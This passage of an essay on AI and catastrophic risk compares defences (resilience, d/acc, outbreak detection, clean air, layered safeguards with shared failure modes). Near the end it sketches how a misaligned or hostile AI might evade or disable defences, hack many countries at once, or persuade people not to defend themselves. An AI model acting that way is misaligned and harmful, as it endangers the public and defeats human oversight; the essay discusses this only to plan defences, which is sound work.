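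The essay mainly argues that no technology has a single balance between offence and defence, because the balance depends on who is fighting whom and what the attacker wants. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out one neighbour's army. Another neighbour has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon but never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so the country is now much less safe from the second neighbour, though safer from the first. A vaccine could have the same effect if only the attacker's side had it, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about the company that releases a disease.

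The essay concludes that people who want to reduce catastrophic risks put too much faith in inventing defences and too little in diplomacy and institutions. This seems right for rival states, since either may strike first and each may see the other's defences as preparation for war. The argument is weaker for a lone terrorist, where the essay accepts that society is always the defender.

Amodei is more hopeful about defending against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. A disease spreads on its own, while people have to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of patients very quickly. He expects much of the damage to happen before they can respond, so he thinks prevention will have to be the main protection until technology shifts the balance towards defence. With cyberattacks, he thinks defence might keep up with attack or even overtake it if people invest enough.

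Buterin goes further and thinks software will eventually strongly favour defenders. An AI that finds security flaws is very dangerous if only attackers have it, but if everyone has it, developers can use it to check their own code before release. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the developer uses the best available AI to find and fix 90 of them. An attacker with the same AI will find few of the other ten, because the AI will mostly miss the same flaws again. An attacker with a different or newer model might find several, so developers need the best models at least as early as attackers do.

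Buterin expects some flaws to remain, because companies will keep writing careless code where security matters little and because it is hard to specify what people actually want. But he thinks neither problem should let an attacker take control of something that keeps people alive. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts. His argument is also weaker for old equipment in power stations and factories, which its owners may be unable to repair quickly.

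*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the overall offense-defense balance for AI as unclear and often contentious. This is to be expected if the balance differs so much between a biological virus and a computer program.

### Making an attack do less harm

Resilience means reducing the harm an attack does even if nobody catches the attacker. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it their main answer to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Training models to refuse harmful requests makes casual misuse harder, and they don't oppose it. But they think these protections can't prevent misuse, so most defences should be downstream, where an attacker tries to use what the AI has produced. For a biological attack, that would include laboratories, hospitals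 and the air in public buildings.

Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that keeping AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Governments that don't invest in resilience may later have to take drastic measures that are more burdensome and less effective. The criticism is convincing for limits on AI models, since a single leak can defeat them. It is less convincing for access limits as a whole, because someone with a leaked model still has to obtain the DNA.

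Buterin calls his programme "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that make defence easier, without giving more power to central authorities. He wants society to put more effort into protecting potential victims and less into hunting attackers.

Limiting the damage from a pandemic would start with detecting the disease earlier. Doctors usually notice a new disease only after people fall ill, but sewage and air samples can reveal it sooner. The PCR tests familiar from Covid-19 detect known genetic sequences. More complex methods can also detect new ones, so they could catch a virus designed to spread without symptoms. If new cases double every five days, finding an outbreak twenty days earlier means facing a sixteenth as many.

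Clean indoor air helps even before anyone knows there has been an attack. Buildings can use ventilation, filters, or far-UVC lamps, which kill airborne microbes with ultraviolet light and appear to be much safer for people than older germicidal lamps. Masks and other protective equipment also work against diseases nobody has seen before, but people have to know when to put them on. With enough good equipment in stock, staff at hospitals and power stations could keep working through an outbreak that would otherwise send them home.

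Scientists can now design an mRNA vaccine for a particular virus very quickly, but it can still take months to become available. Moderna designed one for Covid-19 within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but no regulator in Europe or America authorised an mRNA vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing caused most of the delay, so AI that designs vaccines faster will not be enough on its own to make them available quickly.

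Buterin estimates that better air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, quickly telling people that they are infected might cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or less, and outbreaks would stop growing.

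Those figures are rough guesses, and the fourfold cut from better air would be hard to achieve. If 30 per cent of infections happen in homes and vehicles without clean air, perfect filters everywhere else can cut transmission by a factor of at most 3.3. But partial success would still help. If the three factors were 2, 1.5 and 1.2, together they would cut transmission by a factor of 3.6. Measles would still spread, but the early form of Covid-19, which each patient passed to about three others, would die out.

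Buterin admits that his biological arguments don't cover mirror bacteria or killer drones the size of mosquitoes. He also thinks imperfect defences could deter a powerful AI, because an AI already in a strong position would not want to risk an attack that might partly fail. This is plausible for an AI with a lot to lose, but doubtful for a group like Aum, which kept trying after repeated failures.

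Computer systems also need to be resilient. As WannaCry showed, a software patch doesn't help until organisations install it, and a hospital has to install it without shutting down the machines its patients depend on.

Buterin found one criticism of d/acc especially compelling, that there may not be enough time. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, nobody will have refitted the world's buildings by then. He replies that people should build defences and also be able to slow AI down. If making people liable for harm were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. One way would be to make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. Defenders also have some time before a dangerous AI capability spreads, which Helen Toner calls an "adaptation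 buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but it helps only if people use it for things like installing air filters and repairing software.

### Three imperfect layers

None of these defences is reliable alone, so a lot depends on whether they fail at the same time. Suppose the police miss 40 per cent of biological plots, automatic monitoring of laboratories misses 20 per cent, and health services fail to contain 10 per cent of the outbreaks that result. If the failures are independent, the share of plots that lead to a catastrophe is

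0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that all three rely on the same AI model to recognise dangerous organisms, and that 5 per cent of plots involve something the model can't recognise. All three layers fail against those plots. To keep the comparison fair, let each layer have the same overall failure rate as before, so that it does slightly better against the other 95 per cent. The share that gets through is then

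0.05 + 0.95 × (0.35/0.95) × (0.15/0.95) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 per cent.

Each layer looks as good as before when tested alone, but the whole system fails six to seven times as often. Over ten separate plots, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 8 to 42 per cent.

| Arrangement | Plots that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.8% |
| Three layers with a shared weakness | 5.3% |
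| The same, but the police miss only 20% of plots | 5.1% |
| Three layers with a shared weakness, plus an unrelated fourth layer that misses half | 2.6% |

Making the police twice as good hardly helps, because they still can't recognise the plots that matter most. A mediocre fourth layer of defence helps far more if it doesn't depend on the same model. An air filter, for example, removes particles without identifying them.

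Buterin says his plan will work only if a hostile AI can't control all the local authorities that provide physical security, can't hack every country's defences at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. If any of these conditions fails, many layers of defence could fail together, which is a good reason to keep some defences simple, local and off the internet.

### Attackers, rogue AI and accidents

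A defence that stops a terrorist may do nothing about a misaligned AI or a laboratory leak.

| Defence | Malicious person | Misaligned AI | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | Fails against the undeterrable | Affects only owners and developers | Encourages care |
| Intelligence work | Works best on slow plots with several people | Needs records of what the AI did | There is no plot to find |
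| High-tech panopticon | Strong if the watchers recognise the danger | Sees only the people involved | Might spot careless work |
| Defensive AI | Useful, especially for software | Doubtful if the attacker is more capable | Could catch some mistakes |
| Outbreak detection, clean air and masks | Useful against airborne disease | Useful unless the AI disables or avoids them | Useful against airborne disease |
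| Software repair and backups | Useful | Useful, but a stronger AI may find new flaws | Backups help most |

The measures against disease come closest to working equally well in all three cases, because they act on the microbe regardless of anyone's motives. They may work somewhat less well against a deliberate attack than against an accidental escape, since a clever attacker, human or AI, could get around air filters by looking for a microbe that spreads through water or food. Clean air would also prevent a good deal of ordinary flu, so the money would not be wasted if an attack never came.
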